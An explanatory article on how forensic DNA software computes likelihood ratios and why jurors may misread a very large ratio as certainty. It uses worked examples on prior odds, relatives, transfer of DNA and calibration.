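# How jurors read likelihood ratios from forensic DNA software, and why a large ratio is not a measure of certainty

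## What DNA software computes and what the jury hears

Probabilistic genotyping interprets DNA samples that are too mixed or too faint for an analyst to read by eye. A forensic laboratory gives a computer program the data from a crime sample and the DNA profile of a named person, usually the defendant, and the program reports a likelihood ratio (LR). The LR is the probability of the DNA findings if one account of the sample is true, divided by their probability if a competing account is true. Forensic scientists call these accounts propositions, and a typical pair is "the defendant and one unknown person contributed" and "two unknown people contributed". An LR above 1 favours the first account over the second, and with a good sample it can be in the billions or far higher.

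*(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (Jin and Salehi, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who work in or with public defence offices in the United States. One of them, an expert in technology law, imagined a juror who hears an LR of 800 octillion (an octillion is a 1 followed by 27 zeros) and understands only that the number is big: "And so what that sounds like is certainty." The error rates that came up in the work of this expert and an experienced public defender were mostly 0.01% or smaller, and both expected judges and jurors to attach no importance to a figure like 0.001%.

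This is the defenders' perception, and the study did not measure it. Jin and Salehi spoke to no jurors or judges, and they warn against treating their interviewees as representative of public defenders across the country. Most experiments with mock jurors, research participants who judge a hypothetical case, find that people give large ratios much less weight than probability theory prescribes. It is hard to tell whether a juror has given the number too much or too little weight without knowing where it comes from.

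### From a swab to a chart of peaks

*DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review by Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimates that a forensic DNA profile covers a few thousand of the genome's roughly three billion chemical letters. These letters are spread over some two dozen places or fewer, called loci. At each locus a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats differs from person to person. The variants are called alleles, and analysts label them by their repeat count. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent, so a person's genotype at a locus is a pair, such as 12,13, or 12,12 if both parents passed on the same allele. Hardly anyone shares the whole set of alleles with another person, although many people share any given one.

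The laboratory copies the DNA millions of times, sorts the copies by length and plots them as peaks on a chart. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly follows the amount of DNA. When one person has left plenty of DNA, the chart shows one or two clear peaks at each locus, and different laboratories will read the same profile.

Three or more alleles at a locus point to a mixture, a sample with two or more contributors. The chart does not show which allele belongs to which contributor or exactly how many contributors there were. In *No Longer the Gold Standard*, Stiffelman (2019), a New York public defender, gives the example of three alleles at one locus. They could come from two people who share an allele, from two people, one of whom inherited the same allele twice, or from three or four people whose alleles overlap more.

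Small samples make all this harder. The copying starts from a handful of molecules, so chance strongly affects which ones multiply, and an analyst who runs the same faint mixture twice may get two different charts. An allele that a contributor carries may fail to appear (drop-out), and a stray fragment may produce a peak for an allele that no contributor carries (drop-in). The copying process also sometimes leaves a small extra peak, called stutter, typically one repeat away from the true allele. When one person left a lot of DNA and another left very little, stutter from the larger share can look exactly like an allele from the smaller one.

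### Why analysts turned to software

Older methods treated each peak as either an allele or noise, and each genotype as either present or absent. For mixtures, many American laboratories reported the combined probability of inclusion, which is the chance that a random person would fit the mixture. That calculation is valid only if every allele of every contributor appears on the chart, so drop-out undermines it. Once the analyst has decided that the defendant fits, the result is also the same whatever the defendant's profile.

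In 2006 the DNA commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics pointed to a way out: give each possible combination of genotypes a weight according to its probability, in place of a flat zero or one. Modern programs do this. The human part of the work comes first. The analyst

- chooses the height above which a peak counts as a possible allele (some programs need only a very low cut-off),
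- estimates the number of contributors,
- picks the two propositions, and
- selects a population database, which supplies the frequency of each allele.

The program then tries candidate sets of genotypes, with one genotype for each contributor. For each set, it also tries different values for how much DNA each person left and how badly that DNA had degraded, calculates the peaks that should result, and compares them with the peaks on the chart. STRmix's *Software Has Proven Highly Effective in Resolving Complex Mixed DNA Profiles*, the developer's own account, mentions hundreds of thousands of candidate profiles. Sets that reproduce the chart well get a high weight, and poor ones get a weight near zero. This first stage doesn't require a suspect, and its output can be used to search a database. To form the ratio, the program brings in the named person's profile and, for each proposition,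 adds up the weighted probabilities of all the genotype sets it allows.

Butler and colleagues divide the programs by how much of the chart they use. Discrete programs, such as LRmix and Lab Retriever, allow for drop-out and drop-in but ignore peak heights. Continuous programs, the best known of which are STRmix, TrueAllele and EuroForMix, also model peak heights. Two programs can return different ratios for the same sample.

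These programs have spread quickly. According to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Genotyping* (2024), the record of a workshop, about 10 American laboratories used such software in 2016 and almost 90 in 2023. STRmix began as a tool for the forensic laboratories of Australia and New Zealand, and its vendor now reports 100 user laboratories in the United States, more than 120 worldwide, and results in over 700,000 criminal cases. In *TrueAllele helps over 700 agencies unlock hidden information from DNA evidence*, Cybergenetics claims tens of thousands of cases since 2001 for TrueAllele, the older program. These are vendors' figures, and the agencies TrueAllele has helped do not necessarily run the software themselves. Jin and Salehi repeat a circulating figure that 80% of certified American laboratories use the software, but it came from STRmix in 2022 and included laboratories that were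 still testing the software or had only bought it.

### One locus, worked through

Suppose the chart shows four alleles at a single locus, a, b, c and d, each with a frequency of 0.1 in the population. The defendant's genotype is ab, and the analyst assumes two contributors, unrelated to each other or to the defendant. *Interpreting DNA Mixtures* (Weir, Triggs and colleagues, 1997) gives formulas for cases like this that don't use peak heights.

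If the defendant and one unknown person contributed, the defendant explains a and b, and the unknown person has to be cd. The probability that a random person is cd is

2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02,

with the 2 because either parent could have supplied the c.

If two unknown people contributed, they must supply all four alleles between them. There are six ways to do it: one person is ab, cd, ac, bd, ad or bc, and the other has whatever is left. Each way has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the six together come to 0.0024. So

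LR = 0.02 / 0.0024 ≈ 8.3,

or, in general form, 1/(12 × the frequency of a × the frequency of b).

Now let the peaks at a and b stand several times taller than those at c and d. One person evidently left most of the DNA, and that person, the major contributor, is ab. Five of the six arrangements fall away. If the prosecution's proposition is that the defendant is the major contributor, the ratio becomes

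LR = 0.02 / 0.0004 = 1/(2 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 50.

Real charts are often less clear than this, and a continuous program handles the cases in between. In this example, the LR is 50 times the weight the program gives to the arrangement "ab is the major contributor, cd the minor". Equal weights of one sixth on all six arrangements give the earlier LR of 8.3, while a weight of 0.6 gives 30. For a different defendant, with genotype ac, the matching arrangement might fit the peak heights so badly that its weight is only 0.01. The LR would then be 0.5, and the findings at this locus would count slightly in that defendant's favour.

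The program treats the loci as independent and multiplies their ratios together, so the combined ratio can reach an octillion even though no single locus produces a number that large. The last column below assumes twenty loci exactly like this one.

| Information from the peak heights | LR at one locus | LR over twenty loci |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | about 3 × 10^18 |
| Weight of 0.6 on ab as the major contributor | 30 | about 3 × 10^29 |
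| ab is certainly the major contributor | 50 | about 10^34 |

The 800 octillion in the interview is not an unusual result, since an average of about 31 per locus, multiplied across twenty loci, is enough to reach it. The LR is modest when there are few loci and the alleles are common. Weir and colleagues worked through a rape case using five of the genetic markers in use in the 1990s, and got an LR of 8.9 when they compared the victim and the suspect as the sources of the DNA with the victim and an unknown person.

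The LR depends on the propositions being compared as much as on the peaks. If the sample came from a victim whose genotype is known to be cd, both sides accept that the victim contributed, and the LR for the defendant in the example is 50 even without peak heights. The LR is lower when the alternative contributor is a close relative of the suspect. Butler and colleagues take an example from a 2020 textbook, a two-person mixture at only two loci. The LR was 1,144 when the alternative to the suspect was an unrelated stranger, with a small correction for shared ancestry, but 8 when the alternative was the suspect's untested brother.

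A second suspect complicates the interpretation further. Hicks, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing multiple POI to DNA mixtures*, count five pairs of propositions discussed in the literature for a two-person mixture and two persons of interest. The pairs can seem to contradict one another. In the worked locus, a suspect who is ab and a suspect who is ac would each get an LR of 8.3 when paired with an unknown person, yet they cannot have made the mixture together because neither carries d. A jury that heard only the two separate ratios might well conclude that both suspects were there.

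### From the ratio to the odds

For a clean sample from one person, the LR is 1 divided by the random match probability (RMP), an older and more familiar statistic. The RMP is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the matching profile. If the defendant is the source, a match is certain, apart from laboratory mistakes, so the top of the LR fraction is 1. If an unknown person is the source, the probability of a match is the RMP, which is the bottom of the fraction. An RMP of 1 in 5 billion is therefore the same finding as an LR of 5 billion. This relation generally doesn't hold for mixtures. In the worked locus, the defendant's genotype has a frequency of 0.02, whose reciprocal is 50, but without peak heights or a known second contributor the LR is only 8.3.

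What a juror wants to know is how probable it is that the defendant's DNA is in the sample, and the LR alone does not supply that. The missing ingredient is the prior odds, the odds of one proposition against the other before the DNA findings come in. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the posterior odds, the odds once the findings have been taken into account:

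posterior odds = LR × prior odds.

*On the limitations of probabilistic claims about the probative value* (Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule with a virus test. The test detects 99% of infections and gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy people, so a positive result has an LR of 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. If one person in 200 has the virus, the prior odds are 1 to 199. Multiplying these odds by the LR gives posterior odds of about 1 to 4, or a 20% probability of infection. A person who tests positive is therefore still probably healthy, even though the result is strong evidence of infection.

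Two jurors can hear the same DNA evidence and reach different probabilities without either making a mistake. Stiffelman imagines four teenagers in a car with a gun in the boot. The laboratory finds a DNA mixture on the gun and runs the software once for each teenager. The LRs are a million for the first, 10,000 for the second and 50 for the third. For the fourth, the findings are 10,000 times more probable if he did not contribute. A juror who began with even odds that the third teenager's DNA was on the gun should end at 50 to 1, or 98%. One who began at 1 to 100 should end at 1 to 2, or 33%.

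At 800 octillion this difference hardly matters. If a juror starts out thinking the defendant is no more likely to be a contributor than any of the world's eight billion people, the posterior odds are still about 10^20 to 1. A juror who accepts the number, and accepts that one of the two propositions must be true, has strong reason to treat the defendant as a contributor. So the defenders' complaint must be about whether those two conditions hold, or about what the juror then infers.

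The best-known wrong inference, the prosecutor's fallacy, is to ignore the prior odds and read the LR as the odds that the defendant is the source of the DNA, or is guilty. This confuses the probability of the findings given a proposition with the probability of the proposition given the findings. Butler and colleagues illustrate the error with an old example. A cow almost certainly has four legs, but an animal with four legs is not almost certainly a cow. For the juror who began at 1 to 100, the fallacy turns a 33% probability into 98%. When the LR is enormous, the fallacy hardly changes the answer about whose DNA it is. But a guilty verdict also depends on how and when the DNA got onto the object, which the LR does not address.

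Stiffelman thinks jurors will most likely read the likelihood ratio (LR) as the probability of guilt. The article offers no data on jurors, but it inadvertently shows how easy the wording is to get wrong. Its own explanation of the LR includes the phrase "x times more likely that the suspect is the source", which is the fallacy. Correctly stated, the findings are x times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. Jin and Salehi make a different mistake. To show how hard it is to tell a software result from a traditional DNA statistic, they give an example of each. In the software example, the findings are 5 billion times more probable if three unknown people contributed than if the defendant and two unknown people did, which, read literally, would clear the defendant.

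## What a large likelihood ratio does not tell a juror

When a juror takes an LR of 800 octillion for certainty, the word can cover at least four different questions:

- how strongly the DNA findings favour one proposition over the other,
- how probable it is that the defendant is the source of the DNA,
- how reliable the computed number is, and
- whether the laboratory made a mistake, such as swapping two samples.

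A likelihood ratio (LR) compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the defendant contributed to the sample with how probable it is if the defendant did not. It does not give the probability that the defendant contributed, which also depends on prior odds drawn from the rest of the case. Another program or other settings might have produced a different ratio. The ratio also normally leaves out the chance of a laboratory mistake, which may be far greater than one in an octillion. Statisticians who disagree about how laboratories should report the LR generally accept these limits.

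### How the starting odds change the answer

In *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022) apply an LR of 1 million to three different prior odds, shown in the first three rows below. The last row uses the same arithmetic with a much smaller ratio.

| LR | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability that the defendant is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
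| 1 million | 1 to 10 million | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 million | 1 to 1 million | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 million | 1 to 10,000 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The juror in the last row has much better reason to be sure than the juror in the first row, despite hearing a ratio a thousand times smaller.

Suppose ten million other people could have left a clean, single-person stain, and one person in a million has the matching profile. About ten of the others should match by chance. If nothing else singles out the defendant, he is one of about eleven matching people, so the probability that he left the stain is about 9%.

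Balding (2016), in *Evaluating DNA evidence*, course notes by a statistical geneticist, makes the same argument with an island of 101 people, all equally under suspicion. The culprit has a trait that one person in 100 carries, and so does the suspect. Among the other 100 islanders we should expect one more carrier, so the probability that the suspect is guilty is only a half. With N other possible culprits and a trait of frequency p, the probability is

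1 / (1 + N × p).

Balding uses the formula to argue against commentators who thought that "one in ten thousand" would serve a court as well as "one in a billion". If there are a million other possible culprits and no further evidence, the probability of guilt is about 1% with the first figure and 99.9% with the second.

Other evidence can raise or lower the prior odds. Balding compares two assault cases with a DNA match in each. In one, the victim recognises and names the attacker, who has injuries that fit the allegation and no convincing alibi. In the other, the victim saw nothing useful, and the police compared the crime profile with many people's profiles until they found a match. The man who matched lives in another part of the country and has a good alibi. The match could have the same LR in both cases, yet the first case looks overwhelming and the second needs careful thought.

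Experts have long disagreed about whether a search of this kind changes the LR itself. According to Pawitan (2022), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended in 1996 that experts divide the LR by the number of profiles searched. Balding holds that the search makes the match slightly stronger evidence, because it has also ruled out everyone else in the database. Pawitan holds that the LR stays the same. Whoever is right, there will often be little other evidence against a defendant whom the police found only by searching, and the prior odds should reflect that.

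A juror who treats the LR as the posterior odds is in effect assuming that the prior odds were even. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, restates the prosecutor's fallacy this way and applies it to a murder case in which police found a zip pull in the defendant's garden that was consistent with the victim's jacket. The LR was 101, based on a guess about how many other zip pulls there were in the state. Cuellar set the prior odds at 1 to 505 million, which made the posterior odds about 1 to 5 million. That prior can be challenged because it treats a pull from the defendant's garden as no more likely to be the victim's than any other in the state. But a juror who read 101 as the odds would have made an equally strong assumption, that the prior odds were even, without noticing.

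If the prior probability of a proposition is zero, no LR can raise it. Hicks and colleagues describe a doping case in which the DNA in a urine sample was not the athlete's but shared many alleles with hers. The findings were about a billion times more probable if the urine came from her sister than if it came from an unrelated person. The scientist reported a 99.9999999% probability that the urine was the sister's. The athlete's lawyer replied that the athlete had no sister. She did have a half-sister, but neither proposition covered half-sisters.

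### A brother in place of a stranger

The one-locus example shows how much a close relative can lower the LR. Against an unrelated stranger, it was 50 when the peak heights showed that the major contributor was ab. Suppose instead that the alternative is the defendant's full brother, whose profile nobody has. There are three ways in which he could also be ab:

- With probability 1/4 he inherited the same two alleles from their parents as the defendant did, and is certain to be ab.
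- With probability 1/2 he inherited one of the two, and the other must match by chance, which has a probability of 0.1.
- With probability 1/4 he inherited neither, and both must match by chance, which has a probability of 0.02.

The total is 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.305, and the LR is 1/0.305, or about 3.3. The general formula in Brenner's *Likelihood ratios for sibship and half-sibship* gives the same result. The gap between 50 and 3.3 multiplies from locus to locus.

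| Loci like this one | LR if the alternative is a stranger | LR if the alternative is a full brother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 5 | about 310 million | about 380 |
| 10 | about 10^17 | about 140,000 |
| 20 | about 10^34 | about 2 × 10^10 |

A defendant's full brother has at least a one-in-four chance of having the same two alleles at a locus, however rare they are. The LR comparing the defendant with his brother therefore cannot exceed 4 per locus, or about 10^12 over twenty loci. If the alternative is an identical twin, the LR is 1.

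Even so, 2 × 10^10 is a very large ratio, and with a full profile the existence of a brother will rarely leave much doubt about whose DNA it is. The difference matters more when a sample yields only a few loci, or when there are several close relatives. Balding imagines 102 men under equal suspicion: the defendant, an untested brother and 100 strangers. The brother has a 1 in 100 chance of sharing the defendant's profile, and each stranger has a 1 in a million chance. The probability that the defendant is innocent is then about 1%. Leaving out the brother lowers it to 0.01%, even though no evidence points to him in particular. DNA-View's *Realistic matching odds* quotes an American recommendation for such cases to obtain the profiles of relatives who could have contributed or, failing that, to calculate the probability that they would match.

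Reports usually describe the alternative source as "unrelated" to the defendant. Milot, Baechler and Crispino (2019), in *Must the random man be unrelated?*, think the word misleads people because it may suggest that the defendant's relatives are no longer under consideration, or that the evidence is worthless if he has a brother. They want experts to refer to an unknown person instead. They also argue that the usual calculation already allows for relatives, as long as the scientist knows nothing about them.

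This last claim seems doubtful for very rare profiles. If we draw the alternative source at random from eight billion people, including the defendant's brother, we are very unlikely to draw the brother. But he is so much more likely to match than a stranger that he adds about 6 × 10^-21 to the probability of a match over the twenty loci, while the strangers add only about 10^-34. Milot and colleagues do agree that the scientist must recalculate the LR when a known brother is a possible source.

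### Whose DNA, how it got there, and who committed the offence

Even if a juror is satisfied that the DNA is the defendant's, the charge concerns something he did. Forensic scientists sort propositions into levels by how close they come to the charge. *Reporting Likelihood Ratios*, a set of University of Washington course slides, illustrates the levels with a rape case. At each level, the alternative proposition involves an unknown or different person.

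| Level | Prosecution's proposition | What matters besides the DNA profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-source | The DNA came from the suspect | How common the genotypes are |
| Source | The semen came from the suspect | Whether the material is semen |
| Activity | The suspect had intercourse with the complainant | How DNA moves, how long it lasts and what DNA was already there |
| Offence | The suspect raped the complainant | Consent, about which DNA gives no information |

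Genotyping software usually evaluates only whether a person's DNA is in a sample, not how it got there. That distinction mattered less when a laboratory needed a visible bloodstain to obtain a profile. A few cells are now enough, and people leave cells on one another and on objects all the time.

An LR from the lowest level does not carry over to the levels above it because they compare different things. A man might accept that his DNA is on a weapon but say that he shook hands with the person who used it. The DNA is his whether he gripped the weapon or shook hands, so the rarity of his profile affects the top and bottom of the new ratio equally and cancels out. The new ratio compares the probability of finding that much of his DNA, alone or mixed with someone else's, after a grip with the probability of finding it after a handshake. Well-accepted data and software exist for the rarity of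 a profile. *Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities* explains that to evaluate activities, the scientist also needs to know about DNA transfer and about DNA that was already present.

The murder of four University of Idaho students in November 2022 shows how far apart the two ratios can be. Investigators found a knife sheath beside one of the victims, with one man's DNA on its snap. The LR comparing Bryan Kohberger with an unrelated stranger as the source of the DNA was on the order of 10^27. Kohberger pleaded guilty in 2025, so no jury had to interpret it. Alviar, Wickenheiser and Hall (2026), in *Forensic trace DNA analysis to answer activity-level questions*, tested two ways the DNA could have got there. In one, a man pressed his thumb on the snap of a similar sheath for ten seconds. In the other, he shook hands with a woman for ten seconds,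 and she then pressed the snap. They ran both versions twenty times with bare hands, and again with artificial hands that carried a known amount of DNA.

With bare hands, a direct touch left an average of 0.61 nanograms of the man's DNA on the snap, and transfer through a handshake left an average of 0.055. The team then profiled the DNA from ten runs of each version. After a direct touch, only the man's profile was detectable. After a handshake, five of the ten samples had no alleles above the laboratory's threshold, and the other five had a mixture that included the man, who had never touched the sheath. The woman was the larger contributor in four of those five.

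These results modestly favour direct contact in the Idaho case, because the real sheath had a single man's profile and none of the handshakes produced a single-person profile. To avoid probabilities of zero, Alviar and colleagues add one to the count for each of five possible outcomes. Applied to all ten direct runs, that rule gives a single-person profile a probability of 11/15 after a touch and 1/15 after a handshake, for an LR of 11. (Their table counts only three of the direct runs, which lowers the LR to 7.5.) More runs could justify a larger ratio, but hardly one near 10^27. A handshake is also only one route of indirect transfer, and a direct touch could have happened on another day.

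Likelihood ratios for how DNA got to where it was found are often several orders of magnitude lower than ratios for whose DNA it is, according to *Current state*, Kennedy and Champod's (2026) review of how DNA experts deal with transfer. They cite formal analyses of two American cases, which gave ratios of about 1,300 and 800. Jurors seldom hear figures like these. Kennedy and Champod know of no accredited American laboratory that reports them before trial, so questions about transfer tend to come up for the first time on the witness stand. In a survey of 54 American practitioners, 53% said they would answer in general terms, often by calling one scenario more probable than another, and 45% said they would decline to answer. The jury's only number may then be the ratio for whose DNA it is, and Kennedy and Champod warn that people may apply it to how the DNA got there.

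Sometimes DNA evidence supports the claim that the defendant committed the crime almost as strongly as it supports the claim that the DNA is his. *The impact of commercialization on the evaluation of DNA evidence* gives the example of a complainant with semen on vaginal swabs taken within hours of a rape. The defence accepts that someone raped her, and the defendant says he has never met her. If the semen is his, an innocent explanation is unlikely.

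Even a very strong DNA match can have an innocent explanation, as the Australian case of Farah Jama shows. A swab from a woman's body carried Jama's DNA, and a court convicted him of rape with no other incriminating evidence. Hicks and colleagues quote figures from the case of between 1 in 45 billion and 1 in 14 trillion, along with a remark that one might have to search beyond this planet to find another match. The DNA was Jama's, but it had reached the swab through contamination in the hospital examination room, unconnected with the alleged assault.

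The last step, from what someone did to whether he committed the offence, involves questions that no DNA result can settle. Pawitan borrows an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in which a man is accused of murder and the victim's house contains an unsigned, threatening letter. The typing has three peculiarities that the accused man's typewriter produces and only one typewriter in a million would share. A jury could accept that the letter came from his typewriter and still ask whether he typed it, whether someone was trying to frame him, and whether he had any opportunity to kill the victim.

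## The case for reporting the likelihood ratio as it stands

A DNA expert usually cannot say whether the defendant had a motive, an alibi or an opportunity. Many forensic statisticians therefore want the expert to report the LR and leave the rest to the court. Hicks and colleagues base this argument on the three terms in Bayes' theorem. They assign the LR to the expert because assessing the probability of the DNA findings takes expertise in DNA. They leave the prior and posterior odds to the judge or jury because those odds concern the disputed facts.

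On this view, an expert who calls it "95% probable" that the DNA is the defendant's has taken over part of the jury's work. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, call such statements posterior probabilities and consider them logically untenable. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the LR is 1,000, the expert must have started from prior odds of about 1 to 53, and if it is 1 million, from about 1 to 53,000. Neither figure comes from the DNA. If the expert based the prior odds on other evidence, such as an eyewitness, jurors who also heard the witness may count that evidence twice. If the expert assumed the prior odds, jurors have no chance to disagree with them.

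The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) adopted this division of labour in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). Under it, experts should give the probability of the findings under each proposition, never the probability of the propositions. They may state the LR in numbers, in words, or both. A sample scale runs from "weak support" for an LR between 2 and 10 to "extremely strong support" for an LR of 1 million or more, so 1 million and 800 octillion get the same description. An expert who can find no alternative proposition should say that the report does not assess the value of the findings.

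Morrison and colleagues list the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales among the LR's supporters. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) says that the institute has used LRs in all its departments since 2010. An international standard for interpretation, Part 4 of ISO 21043, *Forensic sciences* (2025), was published in June 2025. It covers every forensic discipline, whether the interpretation is by human judgement or by statistical model. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) explains how laboratories can meet the standard with LRs. These endorsements concern how experts should reason. Morrison, Bali and colleagues reviewed the experiments with lay people and could not say which way of presenting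 an LR lay people understand best.

Supporters also have a mathematical argument, from the statistician I. J. Good, that the LR is more than a convention. The argument assumes that the value of the evidence depends only on two probabilities: x, the probability of the findings if the defendant contributed, and y, their probability if he did not. The probability of both the findings and heads on an unrelated toss of a fair coin is x/2 if he contributed and y/2 if he did not. The toss cannot change the value of the DNA evidence, so x/2 and y/2 must give the same value as x and y. The same holds for any other irrelevant event, so the value can depend only on the ratio x/y.

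Good's argument leaves open whose probabilities x and y should be. Some statisticians object that, under Bayes' theorem, jurors should use their own LR, not an expert's. Defenders of the LR reply that nobody expects jurors to accept the expert's figure without question, and that lawyers can challenge its basis in court.

A jury also has no obvious source for its prior odds. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) answers that prior odds express what the court knows about the particular case, so the court can assign them without frequency data. Even when the LR is so large that the prior odds hardly matter, Hicks and colleagues want the expert to report only the LR. They see this as a matter of professional conduct, because the expert's remit is the findings, not the facts in dispute.

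### Why some supporters reject an error bar

Taroni, Bozza and colleagues argue in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty* (2016) that an LR is complete without a margin of error, even though scientists normally report measurements with one. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, so an expert who is unsure how common a DNA type is should allow for that when choosing the probability, and the result is still one number.

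Suppose an expert thinks a DNA type's frequency is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The probability that a random person has the type is then 2%, and the LR is 50. The expert could instead report a range from 33 to 100, but the 2% already accounts for the uncertainty about the frequency. Taroni and colleagues also see no clear way for a juror to multiply prior odds by a range, and they call the choice of its lower end arbitrary.

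Their general formula averages over all possible frequencies. The expert first describes a belief about the frequency with a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The expert then looks at a database of n people, s of whom have the type, and counts the defendant as one more person who has it. The average frequency, which becomes the bottom of the LR, is

(α + s + 1) / (α + β + n + 1).

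Setting α and β to 1 treats every frequency as equally plausible at the start. If nobody in the database has the type, the LR depends on the size of the database.

| People in the database | Average frequency | LR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2/103 | about 51 |
| 1,000 | 2/1,003 | about 500 |
| 10,000 | 2/10,003 | about 5,000 |

The raw frequency is zero in all three databases, which would make the likelihood ratio (LR) infinite. Averaging accounts for the shortage of data by giving a smaller LR rather than a wider interval.

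The average covers only the doubts the expert included, and it depends on the expert's starting belief. An expert who expected the type to be rare, and set α to 1 and β to 999, would get an LR of about 550 from the database of 100 people instead of 51. Taroni and colleagues accept that two experts can properly reach different LRs. They are less consistent about what an LR is, writing in one passage that its true value is unknown and in another that nothing in nature corresponds to it.

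Other supporters of the LR want experts to address the uncertainty. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016), a reply to Taroni and colleagues, agrees with them about the framework but disagrees about whether experts should address uncertainty. Morrison and Enzinger, in *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, treat the LR as an estimate, based on a sample, of a true but unknown value, so they think the expert should report its precision. In *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), the STRmix group prefers a single best figure, even though its own software supplies a lower bound. ENFSI suggests that experts vary the input probabilities to see how much the LR changes.

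### How often a non-contributor gets a large ratio

A larger LR justifies more confidence in one respect. If the model is correct, a person who did not contribute to the sample has at most a 1/x probability of getting an LR of x or more.

The proof starts from a rule that Hicks and colleagues trace to Alan Turing: the average LR among non-contributors is 1. To average over non-contributors, we multiply the LR of each possible finding by the finding's probability for a non-contributor and add up the results. That probability is also the bottom of the LR, so it cancels:

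average LR = sum of P(finding if non-contributor) × P(finding if contributor) / P(finding if non-contributor) = sum of P(finding if contributor) = 1.

(The sum is slightly below 1 if only a contributor could produce some of the findings.) Let p be the share of non-contributors whose LR is at least x. They add at least p × x to the average, and the others cannot reduce it because no LR is negative. So p × x is at most 1, and p is at most 1/x.

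The locus worked through earlier illustrates the rule. When the major contributor's genotype is certainly ab, the 2% of non-contributors who have that genotype get an LR of 50, and the rest get 0. Their average LR is 0.02 × 50 = 1, and the share who reach 50 is exactly 1/50, the most the rule allows. If the program gives ab a weight of only 0.6, a person with that genotype gets an LR of 30. Still only 2% of non-contributors reach 30, although the rule would allow up to 3.3%.

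The true chance can be much lower than the bound. Perlin (2017), in *Error in the likelihood ratio*, slides from Cybergenetics, works through a rape case in which a search of the UK's DNA database produced 13 profiles. One had an LR of 67,890, and the others had at most 56. The bound for the highest LR is 1 in 67,890, but Perlin calculated that a non-contributor would have an LR that high with a probability of about 1 in 1.1 million.

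The 1/x bound assumes that the program has the right allele frequencies, number of contributors and model of peak heights, and that nobody swapped or contaminated the samples. It also applies only to the kind of non-contributor that the alternative proposition describes. With twenty loci like the one in the worked example, an untested full brother would have a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10^10 of reaching the LR of 10^34, far above the bound of 1 in 10^34. The bound also covers only one comparison at a time. If the police search a database of five million non-contributors, up to five could be expected to have an LR of 1 million or more.

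The bound limits how often non-contributors get a large LR. Even when all the assumptions hold, it does not give the probability that this defendant is a non-contributor. In the earlier example with ten million other possible sources, one non-contributor in a million matched, as the bound allows, yet the probability that the defendant was the source was only 9%. Perlin's slides describe the false match probability as the chance of an error in which an innocent person has at least this LR. A juror could easily mistake that for the chance that the defendant is innocent, which would be the prosecutor's fallacy again.

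Taroni and colleagues object to presenting this kind of figure as evidence in a particular case. Taylor and Buckleton (2015), in *Testing Likelihood Ratios Produced From Complex DNA Profiles*, point out that the share of non-contributors with an LR at least as high as the defendant's must in theory stay within the bound, so observing that it does is not very informative. They consider the average LR among non-contributors a better check on the program.

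### Why error rates do not fit likelihood ratios

A genotyping program reports an LR and makes no yes-or-no decision about whether someone contributed. To calculate a classification error rate, an evaluator has to choose a threshold, such as an LR of 1, and count the results on the wrong side of it. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) sets out the forensic scientist Geoffrey Morrison's objection that this replaces a graded measure with two categories. An example with two imaginary programs, each tested on the same eight people, illustrates the objection.

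| | LRs of four contributors | LRs of four non-contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.5, 10, 100, 1,000 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 2 |
| Program B | 0.5, 10, 100, 1,000 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 2 million |

With a threshold of 1, both programs misclassify two of eight people, an error rate of 25%. But an LR of 2 would do little harm to an innocent defendant, while an LR of 2 million could lead a jury to convict him.

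No single threshold suits every case. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2021) notes that the LR must exceed the inverse of the prior odds before it is more likely than not that the person contributed. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, an LR of 500 is too low, and it is still more likely that the person did not contribute. An evaluator who picks a threshold therefore has to assume prior odds, which are for the jury to assess.

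Morrison and others who accept this argument judge programs by their calibration, which is how well the LRs agree with the results of tests where the truth is known. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 tests on contributors and 10,000 on non-contributors. LRs close to 100 should be about 100 times as common among the contributors, for example 500 against 5. If the counts were 500 against 50, an LR of 100 from this program should have been only about 10. The STRmix group borrows an analogy with weather forecasters. A disagreement between two forecasters shows only that forecasts can differ, but a record of their last 1,000 forecasts would help us decide whom to believe.

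In *A diagnosis of the primary difference between EuroForMix and STRmix* (2023), the group, which develops STRmix, applied this kind of check to its own program and to its competitor EuroForMix. The two programs showed a similar pattern, but for LRs between 0.01 and 10,000, the share of true contributors at a given LR was lower for EuroForMix than for STRmix, and lower than it should have been. EuroForMix therefore made the evidence in that range look more incriminating than it was.

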